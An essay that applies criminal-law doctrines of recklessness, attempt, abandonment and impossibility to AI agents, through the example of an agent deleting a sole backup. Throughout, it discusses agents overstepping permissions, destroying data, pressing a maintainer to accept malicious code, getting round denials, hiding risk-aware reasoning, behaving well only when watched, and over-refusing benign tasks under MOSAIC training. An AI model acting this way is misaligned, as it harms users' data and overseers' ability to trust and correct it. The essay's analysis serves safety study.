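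The House of Lords quashed the boys' convictions in *R v G* in October 2003. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the Lords held that a person who genuinely doesn't perceive a risk may be guilty of "stupidity or lack of imagination", but that neither should expose anyone to conviction for a serious crime. They made an exception for people who get themselves drunk. For criminal damage, people are now reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know of, to take that risk.

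Damage did occur in that case, but the ruling concerns the boys' state of mind, which would have been the same if the newspapers had burned out on the concrete.

Alexander and Ferzan defend a general version of this view in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They hold that people are culpable for choosing to impose risks for insufficient reasons. On their view, negligence is not culpable, however much harm it does, because someone who doesn't notice a risk hasn't chosen to impose it, and people can't decide to notice something that hasn't crossed their minds. A driver who fails to see a pedestrian because he set off without his glasses may still be culpable for setting off, provided he was aware of the danger then.

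Lord Diplock, who gave the leading speech in *Caldwell*, saw no moral difference between ignoring a risk and not troubling to consider whether there is one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended liability for negligence with a weaker claim, that people can fairly be blamed for not thinking if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to do so. Some defenders add that failing to notice something shows how little a person cares about it. This is less convincing, since exhausted parents sometimes forget a child they care about deeply.

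Hart's condition seems the best of these answers. It excuses the 14-year-old girl, who could not have seen the risk, without excusing an adult who could have seen it with a moment's thought. It is also fairly easy to test on an AI agent, because a developer can stop a copy just before the deletion and ask it what might go wrong. If the copy mentions a backup, the agent had the capacity to see the risk and didn't use it. If the copy can't think of anything, judging the original more harshly would be like convicting the girl.

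### What a language model is aware of

Awareness is the hardest element to carry over from people to language models. The clearest evidence of it is a statement in the agent's reasoning, such as "this may be the only backup, but I need the space". A court would treat a similar note in a defendant's diary as strong evidence. AISI's later experiments on Mythos 5, in which the model agreed that an attack would be harmful and went ahead, come close to conscious disregard.

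However, a model's written reasoning can mislead, because the model may mention a danger simply because such remarks are common in its training text, or leave out a danger that affected its choice. If a penalty also makes agents that mention a risk score lower than agents that take the same risk without mentioning it, training will favour the agents that don't mention it, and the developer will lose the evidence that the penalty was based on.

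A warning the agent has read, such as a file named "only copy, do not delete", is harder to hide because it appears in the trajectory whether or not the agent mentions it. But people skim, and models can fail to use text they have processed. A warning restrained Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays but not in AISI's comparable test. A warning in the trajectory therefore shows that the agent had the information, but does not establish that it was aware of the risk in the way recklessness requires.

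Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a folder holds a backup. If the probe succeeds, the model represents something about the risk. But information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does next, so this representation may be closer to a fact that a person knows but hasn't called to mind. Researchers would have more reason to speak of disregard if altering the activity the probe reads changed whether the agent checked.

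Any of these tests has to allow for mistaken beliefs, such as Mythos 5's conclusion that its real targets were simulated. Under the Code, a factual mistake is a defence if it rules out the state of mind the offence requires. A person who sincerely made this mistake might not be reckless, but could still be negligent if a reasonable person would not have made it.

Legal scholars have proposed measures that don't depend on inner awareness. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat a system's predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for a standard of care. They want courts to use these proxies to trace fault to the humans who built and used the system, not to attribute guilt to the system itself. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system's behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of five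 dimensions, including foresight, and averaging the scores. They acknowledge that the test has not been validated. The average would also be a poor guide to recklessness, because a system with no foresight and full marks on the other four dimensions would score 16/5 = 3.2, which falls in the second-highest of their five bands.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems lack intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards of conduct, similar to the reasonable person standard. They would place liability on the people and companies behind the system, who should not be able to lower their duty of care by giving a job to a machine.

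An objective standard has a clear advantage in the backup example. A judge can compare what the agent did with what it should have done given its evidence, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its reasoning. The drawback is that the standard treats the two agents at the start of this section alike, although a developer would want to know which one needs to get better at noticing risks and which at acting on the risks it notices.

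### A number for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to calculate how blameworthy an act is for a particular outcome. Let $a$ be the act, $a'$ an alternative and $\varphi$ the bad outcome. They begin with how much more likely the act makes the outcome than the alternative would:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a) - \Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a')\big).$$

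Some alternatives are too costly to demand. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying in his place, few people would blame him for doing nothing. The formula therefore reduces blame according to the extra cost of the alternative, where $c$ is the cost of an act:

$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

The number $N$ must be greater than the cost of any available act, and a larger $N$ gives cost less weight. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of $db_N$ across the alternatives.

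In the backup example, $a$ is deleting unchecked and $a'$ is checking first. With a perfect check, $\delta$ is 0.001 − 0 = 0.001. The check costs 0.01 more, so if $N$ is 1,

$$db_1 = 0.001 \times \frac{1 - 0.01}{1} = 0.00099.$$

Nothing in this calculation records whether the records survived. The probabilities are those that held before the agent acted, so the result is 0.00099 if the only backup is gone and 0.00099 if copies turn up elsewhere. It changes only with the probability that one puts in:

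| Probability of losing the records if the agent deletes unchecked | Source of the probability | Degree of blameworthiness ($N = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The agent's evidence | 0.00099 |
| 1 in 10,000 | The same evidence, with good reason to be 90% sure of a simulation | 0.000099 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The overconfident agent's own estimate | 0.00000099 |
| 0 | The facts, given the other copies | 0 |

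Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the user of their formula choose which probability to enter. They would not use the estimate of a drunk driver who thinks an accident unlikely, or of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. For the doctor, they would use the probability he should have had, which amounts to blaming him for negligence. The formula doesn't settle Hart's dispute with Alexander and Ferzan, because the user has to take a side in it before entering a probability.

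The result is small partly because it doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is. If the odds and costs were the same, deleting a shopping list would get the same 0.00099 as deleting twenty years of measurements. Multiplying by the loss of 1,000 gives 0.99 units, close to the expected loss of 1. That step, which isn't part of their definition, turns a degree of blame into something like a risk-based penalty.

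The formula also assigns some blame to risks that Hand's test would permit. If the check cost 2 units, twice the expected loss, Hand's test would let the agent skip it. With $N$ set at 10, the degree of blameworthiness would still be 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, only slightly less than before. Because $N$ always exceeds the cost, a costly alternative can reduce blame but never remove it. A developer who used the formula as a penalty would need to add a threshold, or agents would lose points for every reasonable risk they took.

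Beckers (2023) argues in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if its act caused the outcome, and blameworthy for it only if responsible for it. A careless agent that destroys nothing is therefore not to blame for any loss, though one could still criticize how it acted. Beckers also requires agents to minimize, where possible, both the probability that the outcome will occur and the probability that they will cause it.

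The extra requirement matters when several agents work on the same disk. Suppose each is certain that another will delete the folder if it doesn't. Deleting it then makes no difference to the probability of loss, so $\delta$ is zero and none of them is blameworthy under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Beckers discusses two assassins whose bullets hit a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, but both are clearly responsible for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could answer that one should assess the agents as a group, as they suggest for fishermen who together empty a fishery, but they don't say how to divide the blame among the members.

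Intention doesn't affect the degree of blameworthiness either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, roughly by asking whether the agent would still have acted if the act had no effect on the outcome. The careless agent would still have deleted the folder because it wanted the space, whereas the agent in the foiled-intent variant would have had no reason to. Yet if the system grants such commands only one time in 1,000, the degree of blameworthiness of the agent that set out to destroy the backup is 0.001, almost exactly the same as the careless agent's.

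## What makes a failed attempt punishable

Criminal law treats the two agents differently, although the blameworthiness formula gives them almost the same score. The agent that wanted the records gone attempted to destroy them, while the other was only careless. An act can be an attempt even if it is unlikely to succeed. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will almost certainly miss is still trying to kill.

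An attempt usually requires an intention to commit the offence and conduct that goes beyond preparing for it. Legal systems differ on how far beyond the conduct must go.

### How far is far enough

An American law journal invited scholars to discuss a man who takes a loaded gun from his late father's home and drives to his ex-wife's house. He hides in the bushes and watches her and a man he suspects is her lover. He then turns away, and the police find the gun on him the next day. In *Attempt, Preparation, and Harm*, Hasnas assumes that the ex-husband went there to kill them both but never took the gun out.

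The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that conduct amounts to an attempt only when it comes dangerously close to success, so his test depends on how much remains to be done. The Model Penal Code's test depends instead on what the person has already done. According to the text reproduced in OpenCasebook, the person must have taken a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and that step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. The textbook chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* justifies this test on the ground that someone who acts on such a plan is dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if he is still far from carrying it out.

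England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Jones* (1990), the Court of Appeal treated getting a gun, shortening it, loading it and going to the scene as preparation. It found enough evidence of attempted murder once the defendant had climbed into his victim's car and pointed the gun at him.

The table applies the three tests to the ex-husband and adds two acts at the end. The entries are likely results, since courts apply all three tests loosely.

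| Act | Dangerous proximity | More than merely preparatory | Substantial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the loaded gun | No | No | Doubtful |
| Drives to the house | No | No | Probably |
| Watches from the bushes, gun hidden | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes |
| Draws the gun and aims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fires and misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the destructive agent searches the disk for the backup, removes a lock that protects the folder and then issues the deletion command. By the time the system refuses, the agent has nothing left to do, so its conduct is enough under every test. The Code doesn't require a substantial step at that point. OpenCasebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt* requires only that a person did something with the purpose of causing the result, or believing that it would cause that result without further conduct on his part. If a monitor had cut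 the agent off during the search, its conduct would probably not be an attempt under Holmes's test, but it might be under the Code's.

### Thoughts or conduct

Failed attempts often hurt nobody, so punishing them needs a justification other than harm. Subjectivists base it on the attempter's state of mind. They have to explain how punishing an attempt differs from punishing a thought, and they usually answer that the intention, unlike most wicked thoughts, was firm enough to produce action. Objectivists base the justification on the conduct, which may be dangerous or come close to causing harm, and must explain what was wrong with it when it did no damage.

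Hasnas takes the objectivist side. He accepts that a prosecutor could charge the ex-husband with attempted murder under the Code, and he objects to the Code for that reason. If a heartbroken man hoping for a glimpse of his former wife had stood in the same bushes and happened to be carrying a gun, his freedom would depend on persuading a jury of what he had been thinking. In the Alabama case *McQuirter v. State* (1953), a Black man's conviction for attempted assault with intent to rape rested on his walking down a street behind a white woman and on highly suspect evidence of his thoughts.

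Hasnas would punish an attempt only if the conduct would alarm an average citizen who saw it, and only if the alarm fit the crime in question. Someone lurking in the bushes would also cause alarm, but as a trespasser or a stalker. Hasnas admits that some truly dangerous people, including the ex-husband, would escape punishment.

The destructive agent would probably also escape punishment under Hasnas's view. Deleting a large folder looks routine when the instruction is to free disk space, and an onlooker who saw only the command would have no reason for alarm. Hasnas accepts that some attempts will go unpunished because he thinks a state that can imprison people on suspicion endangers citizens more than criminals do. A developer who lowers a score isn't imprisoning anyone, and can read much more than the command. But there is still a risk of guessing wrongly at thoughts, because a judge model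 can also misread an ordinary deletion as sinister.

### If success is forbidden, so is trying

Gideon Yaffe, a philosopher and law professor at Yale, thinks subjectivists and objectivists both start in the wrong place. In *Criminal Attempts* (2014), he imagines a father who tells his daughter she'll lose her ice cream if she jumps on the sofa, and then catches her charging toward it. She objects that he never told her not to *try* to jump on it. That's true, but she still deserves to lose the ice cream.

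Yaffe draws from this the Transfer Principle, which holds that if the law legitimately criminalizes certain conduct, it also legitimately criminalizes attempts at that conduct. On his view, the first and most natural description of what the man did is already wrongful, because he was trying to burn down a house and the ban on burning down houses covered that. Subjectivists and objectivists both begin instead with a harmless description, such as "all he did was light a match", and look for something to add to it.

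The principle depends on what counts as trying, and ordinary language suggests at least two wrong answers. In a wide sense, people try to do whatever they would have done had they succeeded. A traveller who reaches for someone else's suitcase, which looks like his own and carries his name tag because of an airline mix-up, would then wrongly count as attempting theft. In a narrow sense, people try to do only what their intention commits them to bringing about. A courier who is sure that his package contains cocaine, but would carry talcum powder for the same fee, would then wrongly count as not attempting to smuggle cocaine.

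Yaffe takes a middle position by pointing out that an intention can commit someone to a fact without committing them to promote it. Someone who intends to run at nine o'clock needn't do anything to make it nine. But it would be irrational to call off the run *because* it is nine, or to complain afterwards that the hour wasn't part of the plan. Likewise, the courier can't reasonably back out because the powder is cocaine, since that was part of his plan. The traveller's plan, by contrast, never included taking somebody else's bag.

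A person attempts a crime when he has an intention that commits him in one of these ways to every element of the completed crime, and that intention guides what he does. It guides him if he would have gone on to do what he intended, given the ability and opportunity and no change of mind. Yaffe thinks this is what Holmes meant by dangerous proximity. The destructive agent easily fits the definition because it intended the loss of the records and would have deleted them if it had had permission.

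The account also bears on the July incident, in which the last step was up to a human maintainer. On Yaffe's view, asking someone else to act can be an attempt if the offence consists in causing a result rather than personally performing a particular act. The result at issue was malicious code in other people's software, which an agent can try to bring about by pressing a stranger to accept the code.

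One objection is that the account of guidance is imprecise, because nobody can be sure what would have happened without the obstacles. Yaffe concedes this and says that the imprecision is unavoidable, since a court needs to know what would have happened.

Some reasons for punishing a completed crime also don't seem to apply to attempts. Courts punish murderers partly to express solidarity with the victims, and a harmless attempt has no injured victim. Yaffe replies that the victims of murder still help explain why attempted murder is a crime, even if solidarity with them doesn't. That seems right, but a sceptic can still explain the sofa case on practical grounds, because stopping children on the run-up is a good way to protect sofas. The father's penalty would then be justified only if it protects sofas, and the wrongness of the jump need not make the run-up wrong.

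Alexander and Ferzan object to punishing people who could still turn back. They hold that a person acts culpably only once he has unleashed a danger he can no longer control, so the girl halfway to the sofa should not be punished. Yaffe can answer that a runner who might stop is still trying to reach the finish line. The destructive agent had already sent its command, so this dispute affects only agents that someone interrupts before that point.

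### Nobody tries to be careless

In almost every American jurisdiction, a person who fires into an occupied room without intending to kill is not guilty of attempted murder, though they may be guilty of reckless endangerment, according to the textbook chapter *§ 27.05 Mens Rea of Criminal Attempts*. Even an intention to injure severely isn't enough for attempted murder, although it would support a murder conviction if the victim died.

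The usual explanation for requiring intent is that attempting means trying, and nobody tries to kill by accident. Hasnas goes further and argues that attempted reckless endangerment should not be an offence. However, this reasoning seems to rest somewhat on the dictionary definition of "attempt". Cahill (2007), in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law*, points out that most American codes punish reckless killing and nearly all have a general attempt provision, and he finds the relation between the two more complex than it appears. In *People v. Thomas* (1986), Colorado's Supreme Court upheld a conviction for attempted reckless manslaughter. A more practical reason not to extend attempt to recklessness is that endangerment offences already cover dangerous carelessness, with more suitable penalties.

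For Yaffe, recklessness about the circumstances of an act, but not about its results, can sometimes be enough for an attempt. For example, someone who tries to buy a stereo off the back of a truck, knowing that it may well be stolen, intends to receive *possibly* stolen goods. If the stereo is stolen, he can't complain that the world differs from his plan, so he has attempted to receive stolen property even if the purchase fails. If it isn't stolen, he has made no such attempt, so two buyers with the same thoughts can differ in guilt. Yaffe accepts this because he thinks that what an intention commits a person to can depend on the facts.

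The backup example shows that whether an agent attempted a harm can depend on what we class as a "circumstance" and what we class as a "result". Suppose that an agent suspects that a folder holds the only backup, tries to delete it anyway to free space, and is denied permission. If "being the only backup" is a circumstance of the folder, then on Yaffe's view the agent attempted to destroy the only backup, provided that the folder really held it. If "losing the records" is a result of the deletion, the agent was only reckless about that loss and did not attempt to cause it. Both descriptions are natural, so a developer who wrote the rule in terms of attempts would have to choose one before grading anything.

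In the luck variant, the agent never considered the backup, so a rule against attempts doesn't cover this case. It needs a separate rule, comparable to an endangerment offence, and agents should learn different things from the two rules. The careless agent needs to learn to check what is in a folder before deleting it, but learning to check would only make an agent that intends destruction better at finding the right folder.

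### Intent for algorithms

Hal Ashton draws on the criminal law of England and the United States to define intent for algorithms that learn their own behaviour. His definitions assume that the system can foresee what its actions may cause and prefers some outcomes to others, but not that it is conscious. He leaves open whether an algorithm could deserve blame.

On this account, an agent *directly* intends a result if it had some alternative to its action, can observe or infer the result, foresees that the action can cause it, and aims at it. The result need not be likely. Because an algorithm may have no written list of aims, Ashton instead asks, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, whether the agent would have acted differently if the action couldn't produce the result.

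To apply this to the foiled-intent variant, a developer could rerun the agent from the moment before the deletion, with an added note that the records have a safe copy elsewhere. If the agent now leaves the folder alone or looks for the copy, it was trying to destroy the records. But the agent also has an instruction to free disk space. If it wanted both the space and the destruction, it might delete the folder anyway, and the developer would wrongly clear it. Adding an equally large folder of junk to the rerun would help, since the agent would then have no reason to prefer the backup folder for the space.

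Ashton also counts the necessary means to an intended end as directly intended. An English court reasoned the same way in 1960 about a man who had bribed a mayor to expose corruption, finding that he had intended to corrupt an official. The malicious code in the July incident was likewise a means to finishing a task, and that doesn't make it unintended. It is harder to say whether the code was a *necessary* means, though in several runs the agent believed the permitted scope contained no solution.

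*Oblique* intent covers side effects. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money doesn't want the passengers dead, but knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. For Ashton, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if, by the agent's own estimate, it is almost certain to follow from the action or from achieving the agent's aim. Results the agent is trying to prevent don't count, so a robot surgeon that operates on a nearly hopeless patient doesn't obliquely intend the patient's death.

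This matters for an agent that has read that the folder holds the sole copy and wants only the space. Let $a$ be the command, $y$ the freeing of the space and $x$ the loss of the records. If the system grants such commands one time in 1,000, then

$$\Pr(x \mid a) = 0.001, \qquad \Pr(x \mid a, y) \approx 1.$$

The agent can't believe that its command will destroy the records, so the belief part of the Code's definition of attempt doesn't apply. But under Ashton's definition it obliquely intends their loss, because the records would be lost if it succeeded. Ashton's result seems better, because the agent was ready to sacrifice the records and only the permission system stopped it.

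An agent has *ulterior* intent if it can foresee circumstances in which it would intend the result and has already committed itself to acting if they arise. The agent in the example would have ulterior intent if, after the denial, it scheduled the same command for six o'clock, when an administrator logs in, but not if it only remarked that administrators have more permissions.

Ashton suggests that a model with fixed parameters is arguably committed in this way to whatever it would do in any situation, and that releasing one with a criminal disposition might already amount to an attempt under the 1981 Act. He expects that to cause problems. The inference also seems hasty, because English law also requires an act that is more than preparatory, and having a disposition isn't an act.

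### What a trajectory can show

What an agent does after a command is refused often reveals more about its intent than the command itself. Yaffe observes that people keep adjusting to obstacles that stand in the way of what they intend. Someone who means to keep a prisoner in a room locks the door, and throws the deadbolt when the prisoner picks the lock. An agent that wants the records gone might respond to a denied deletion by overwriting the files with zeros, which destroys them without freeing any space, or by looking for other copies. An agent that wants space will more likely move on to the next large folder.

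Plenty of behaviour, such as retrying with higher privileges, fits both sabotage and overeager cleanup. If the run ends when access is denied, there may be no later behaviour to interpret. An explicit statement of the goal ("the backup has to go") is stronger evidence, but the model may be playing a role that the prompt suggested or repeating an instruction that an attacker hid in a file.

Reruns can fill some of these gaps, but a developer would need dozens of them, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next and a single rerun proves little. Even a large difference between reruns with and without a safe copy shows how the model tends to behave from that point. It doesn't strictly show why the agent acted as it did originally. A criminal court would be wary of inferring the reason for an act from a tendency, because that comes close to convicting people for their character.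 The inference is less of a problem in training, where the tendency is what the developer wants to change.

### Turning back

Arin Ahmed set out to commit a suicide bombing, got out of the car, saw mothers with their children, and changed her mind. Many people feel that the law should treat her differently from a bomber whom the police stop at the same spot.

Under the Model Penal Code she would apparently have a complete defence, and 26 American jurisdictions follow the Code on this point. The abandonment must be voluntary, so it doesn't count if the person stopped because detection became more likely or the crime turned out to be harder than expected. It must also be complete, which rules out waiting for a better moment or switching to a similar victim.

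Yaffe thinks that abandoning an attempt should reduce the sentence but never cancel guilt. Ahmed had already attempted the crime when she turned back, and her change of heart can't undo that. Yaffe bases the reduction on one aim of sentencing, which is to chothe smallest penalty that would have given the offender, by her own standards, enough reason to refrain. Someone who stops for good reasons has shown that she could find enough reason without any threat. This removes one argument for a heavy sentence, but others remain, such as deterring other people.

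This explains why the motive for abandoning an attempt matters. A robber who leaves because he spots a new camera was weighing the likely punishment, and might have carried on if it had been lighter. The same reasoning applies to a case that the Code's list omits. George Taylor broke off an attempted rape because his victim had persuaded him that she would see him willingly. A New York court held that he had not completely renounced the crime, although nothing suggested that he planned to return to it. Yaffe agrees that Taylor deserved no leniency, but his reason is that, for all anyone knows, Taylor preferred consent partly because rape carries a heavy penalty.

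A simpler argument for leniency toward people who abandon an attempt is that it gives them an incentive to stop. Yaffe objects that offenders already have that incentive, because completing a crime usually brings a heavier penalty than failing at it. He also argues that a person who stops in order to get a lighter sentence isn't the sort of person who deserves one.

Neither objection matters much in training. If a trajectory counts as unsafe whenever any step is unsafe, an agent that stops gets the same label as one that finishes, so stopping does not already reduce the penalty. The developer also doesn't have to determine whether the agent deserves a better score, because the purpose of the score is to make stopping more common. Anthropic's replays of the July incident suggest how rare stopping can be.

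The Code's exclusions are still useful because of what rewards can teach an agent, not because of what it deserves. If an agent breaks off because it has noticed a monitor and is rewarded for stopping, it may learn to stop when someone is watching. The reward for stopping must also stay below the reward for never starting. Otherwise an agent could do best by starting a deletion just to call it off.

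### Early refusal and late retreat

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a training method built around this kind of ordering. The agent plans, optionally writes out a safety check, and then either acts or calls a tool that refuses the task and ends the run. It attempts each task four times, and a judge model (GPT-4o) compares the attempts in pairs and picks the better one or marks a tie. The judge sees the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, which the Microsoft team says helped it attribute intent.

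An attempt's reward $\mathcal{R}$ for safety and appropriateness is the sum of its results against the other three, with $\mathcal{P}$ equal to 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

$$\mathcal{R}(t_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathcal{P}(t_i, t_j).$$

Smaller terms reward correct formatting and discourage long-windedness. The team compares pairs because a single score can fail to distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps and then backs out. The judge's instructions require an agent to refuse a harmful task straight away.

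Suppose four agents receive a harmful request to destroy a backup. One refuses immediately, one starts and then stops, and two finish. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. If the judge ranks the agents in that order, the algorithm gets the signals below. The last column shows the signals a plain safe-or-unsafe label would give.

| Attempt | Sum of comparisons | Relative to the average of 1.5 | Safe-or-unsafe label, relative to its average of 0.25 |
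|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 3 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| Starts, then stops | 2 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Finishes | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Finishes | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

With the plain label, training discourages stopping exactly as much as finishing. With the comparisons, it encourages stopping, but this depends on how the other agents behaved. If the other three had all refused at once, the agent that started and then stopped would have scored 0 against an average of 1.5, and training would have discouraged what it did. So the method encourages starting and then stopping in a model that usually goes through with the harm, and discourages it in a model that usually refuses, which is roughly what a developer should want.

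On the AgentHarm benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that MOSAIC cut the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 0.18 to 0.09 and raised its refusal rate on harmful tasks from 74% to 87%. When they replaced the comparisons between trajectories with a separate verdict on each, the harm score was 0.14 and the refusal rate 79%. The version with comparisons also refused more of AgentHarm's benign tasks (15% against 10%) and completed fewer ordinary tasks on another benchmark (84% against 89%). MOSAIC did not make every model safer. Phi-4's refusal rate fell from 43% to 19% on benign tasks, but it also fell from 94% to 88% on harmful ones.

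The team says comparisons did better because they are sensitive to when an unsafe step occurs. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The judge that assessed trajectories separately could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", so a finer scale might have closed some of the gap without comparisons. The benchmarks also recorded whether agents refused and how much harm they did, but not how many steps they took before turning back.

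## Impossible attempts and actions taken in a simulation

The destructive agent's command failed only because the system denied it permission. A command to delete a simulated backup can't destroy anybody's records, whatever the permissions, because no records exist. Lawyers call this an impossible attempt, meaning one that could not have succeeded because the facts were not as the person believed. English judges disagreed for more than a century about whether an impossible attempt is a crime.

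### Corned beef, a video recorder and some snuff

In *R v Collins* (1864), the court decided that a thief who puts his hand into an empty pocket has not attempted theft, because there is nothing to steal. Around 1890 other judges rejected that decision but gave no reasons, so the question stayed open until the House of Lords considered it in *Haughton v Smith* (1973).

Police stopped an overloaded van carrying stolen corned beef south from Liverpool, hid two officers inside and let it continue, hoping to catch the buyers. Roger Smith met the van at a motorway service area and directed it to London. The prosecution conceded that the corned beef had stopped being stolen goods when the police took control of it, so it charged Smith only with *attempting* to handle stolen goods. The House of Lords held that he was not guilty of that either, because he had done everything he set out to do and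 it was not the crime he had in mind.

Lord Reid imagined a man who stabs his sleeping enemy and later learns that the enemy was already dead. He said the law "cannot be so asinine" as to call this attempted murder. He accepted that the man might deserve punishment as much as someone who stabs a living person, but he thought a conviction would punish only a guilty intention. He would still convict a poisoner who used too small a dose, since a larger one would have worked. On this reasoning, the agent that lacked permission resembles the poisoner, and the agent that deletes a simulated folder resembles the man who stabbed a corpse.

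Parliament then changed the law. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of an attempt "even though the facts are such that the commission of the offence is impossible". The court must treat the person's intention as criminal if it would have been criminal had the facts been as the person believed.

This seemed to settle the matter, but in *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) the Lords acquitted a woman who had bought a video recorder believing it was stolen, though there was no evidence that it was. The majority thought her guilty belief could not turn an otherwise innocent purchase into an offence.

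The House of Lords reversed itself a year later in *R v Shivpuri* (1986). Shivpuri had agreed to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs for £1,000 and pass the contents on. He believed the packages held heroin or cannabis, but they held snuff or a similar harmless powder. The Lords upheld his conviction. Lord Bridge, who had written one of the two main opinions in *Anderton*, now said that decision was wrong, because every failed attempt is innocent if one ignores what the person was trying to do. He gave the example of a man who stabs a bolster (a long pillow) in a bed. The man attempts murder if he believes the bolster is his enemy, but does nothing wrong if he knows what it is.

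This rule, which judges people on the facts as they believed them, has some strange results. A man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, thinking it belongs to someone else, is guilty of attempted theft. The Law Commission, which had proposed the reform, accepted this but thought it unrealistic to suppose that anyone would prosecute. If a judge model scores every trajectory it receives, a developer can't rely on such cases being left out.

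### Two kinds of impossibility

American courts reached much the same rule in cases arising from undercover operations. In *United States v. Crow* (1999), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a man's conviction for attempting to sexually exploit a minor. He believed he was writing to a 13-year-old girl online, but his correspondent was an adult police officer. He argued that the offence requires an actual minor. The court answered that factual impossibility is no defence if the defendant could have committed the crime had the circumstances been as he believed.

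Older cases had treated *legal* impossibility as a defence, but not *factual* impossibility. In a similar case two years later, *United States v. Farner* (2001), the same court called the distinction "elusive at best". Farner argued that his crime was legally impossible because the statute doesn't cover approaches to adults. The trial court said it was factually impossible because he failed only through circumstances he didn't know about. Both descriptions are accurate, and both also fit the simulated backup. The agent failed because the records didn't exist, and also because no rule forbids deleting records that don't exist.

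Legal impossibility is still a defense, but only when the intended act isn't a crime. The *Farner* court recalled a group who had planned to lure a man into Mexico and kidnap him there, which wouldn't have violated the federal kidnapping statute even if the plan had succeeded. In *Criminal Attempts*, Yaffe gives the example of a married man who fails to seduce someone and turns himself in because he wrongly believes that adultery is a crime. The police laugh and send him home.

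An agent might read a public log file while wrongly believing that its instructions forbid it. The agent attempts no prohibited harm, and a court would not punish a person who did the same. A developer has more reason than a court to care, because an agent that ignores a restriction it only imagines may also ignore a real one.

### Death by curse

If a man is judged on the facts as he believes them to be, then trying to kill his neighbour with a curse seems to be attempted murder, because he believes the curse will work.

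Some scholars would allow a defence of "inherent impossibility". According to the textbook chapter *§ 27.07 Defense*, it applies when a reasonable person would see the method as completely inappropriate to its purpose, and one American state has put it in a statute. German law does not go as far. Under the criminal code reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Attempt*, the offender is still guilty, but the court may discharge him without punishment if he failed, through gross ignorance, to realize that the attempt could never have succeeded.

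Hasnas (2002) goes further in *Once More unto the Breach* and defends the old impossibility defence as a whole. He argues that commentators found it confusing because they focused on what the early courts said and overlooked what they did. This position fits his suspicion of convictions based on thoughts.

A weak language model can make a mistake comparable to that of a man who tries to hurt someone with a curse. Suppose the model is trying to delete a backup and writes "delete the backup" in a text file, mistaking this for a working command. One argument for sparing the man is that he is unlikely ever to hurt anybody by this method. That argument is weaker for the model, because the next round of training may well teach it the right command. However, a useless command is poorer evidence of intent than a working one, since the model may only have been producing plausible text.

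### Why belief counts as intention

It isn't obvious why a belief should count as part of what someone was trying to do. Mrs Ryan wanted a cheap video recorder, and she believed the one she bought was stolen. In *Shivpuri*, Lord Hailsham, who joined in upholding Shivpuri's conviction, suggested that this belief formed no part of her intention. Lord Bridge replied that if the recorder had been stolen, she could not have escaped conviction by saying that she bought it for its low price.

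Yaffe explains the link by asking how a belief becomes part of an intention. Someone who knows that a candidate owns a dog can intend to vote for that candidate without intending to vote for a dog owner, because the dog doesn't matter to him or isn't on his mind. But people seldom overlook the facts that make their conduct criminal. Someone who believes that goods are stolen and intends to buy them almost certainly intends to buy stolen goods. Yaffe therefore treats the belief as creating a presumption of that intention, which the defendant can rebut by showing that he never connected the belief with what he intended to do.

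On his account, a missing circumstance doesn't excuse a defendant who believed it was present, but it does excuse one who was merely reckless about it, like the buyer who knows that the stereo on the truck may be stolen. A buyer who never considers the matter does not attempt to buy stolen goods, whether or not the stereo is stolen and even if he should have considered it, because his intention can't include a thought about stolen goods that he never had.

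Yaffe's view offers an answer to a puzzle that Lord Reid posed in 1973. A man marries a woman whose husband disappeared some time ago and has since died. The groom may think it highly probable, quite likely or only slightly likely that the husband is alive. Lord Reid could not see how a theory based on belief would deal with these three cases. On Yaffe's view, the groom attempts bigamy only if his confidence that the husband is alive amounts to outright belief.

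That rule is clear, but a lot depends on where confidence becomes belief. A groom who is 95% sure might count as believing or as merely suspecting. The boundary would be no easier to find in a language model, whose output may give a fact a 95% chance of being true in one run and present it as certain in the next.

### One simulated folder, three agents

These cases apply to the simulated backup only if the agent intended the records to be lost and believed the folder was real. An agent that deletes the folder through carelessness does not intend that loss, so it has not made even an impossible attempt. It is more like a driver who speeds on a closed test track that he believes is a public road. Nobody in the simulation has a complaint that could explain why the deletion was wrong, so the case against the agent rests on how it treated the evidence it had.

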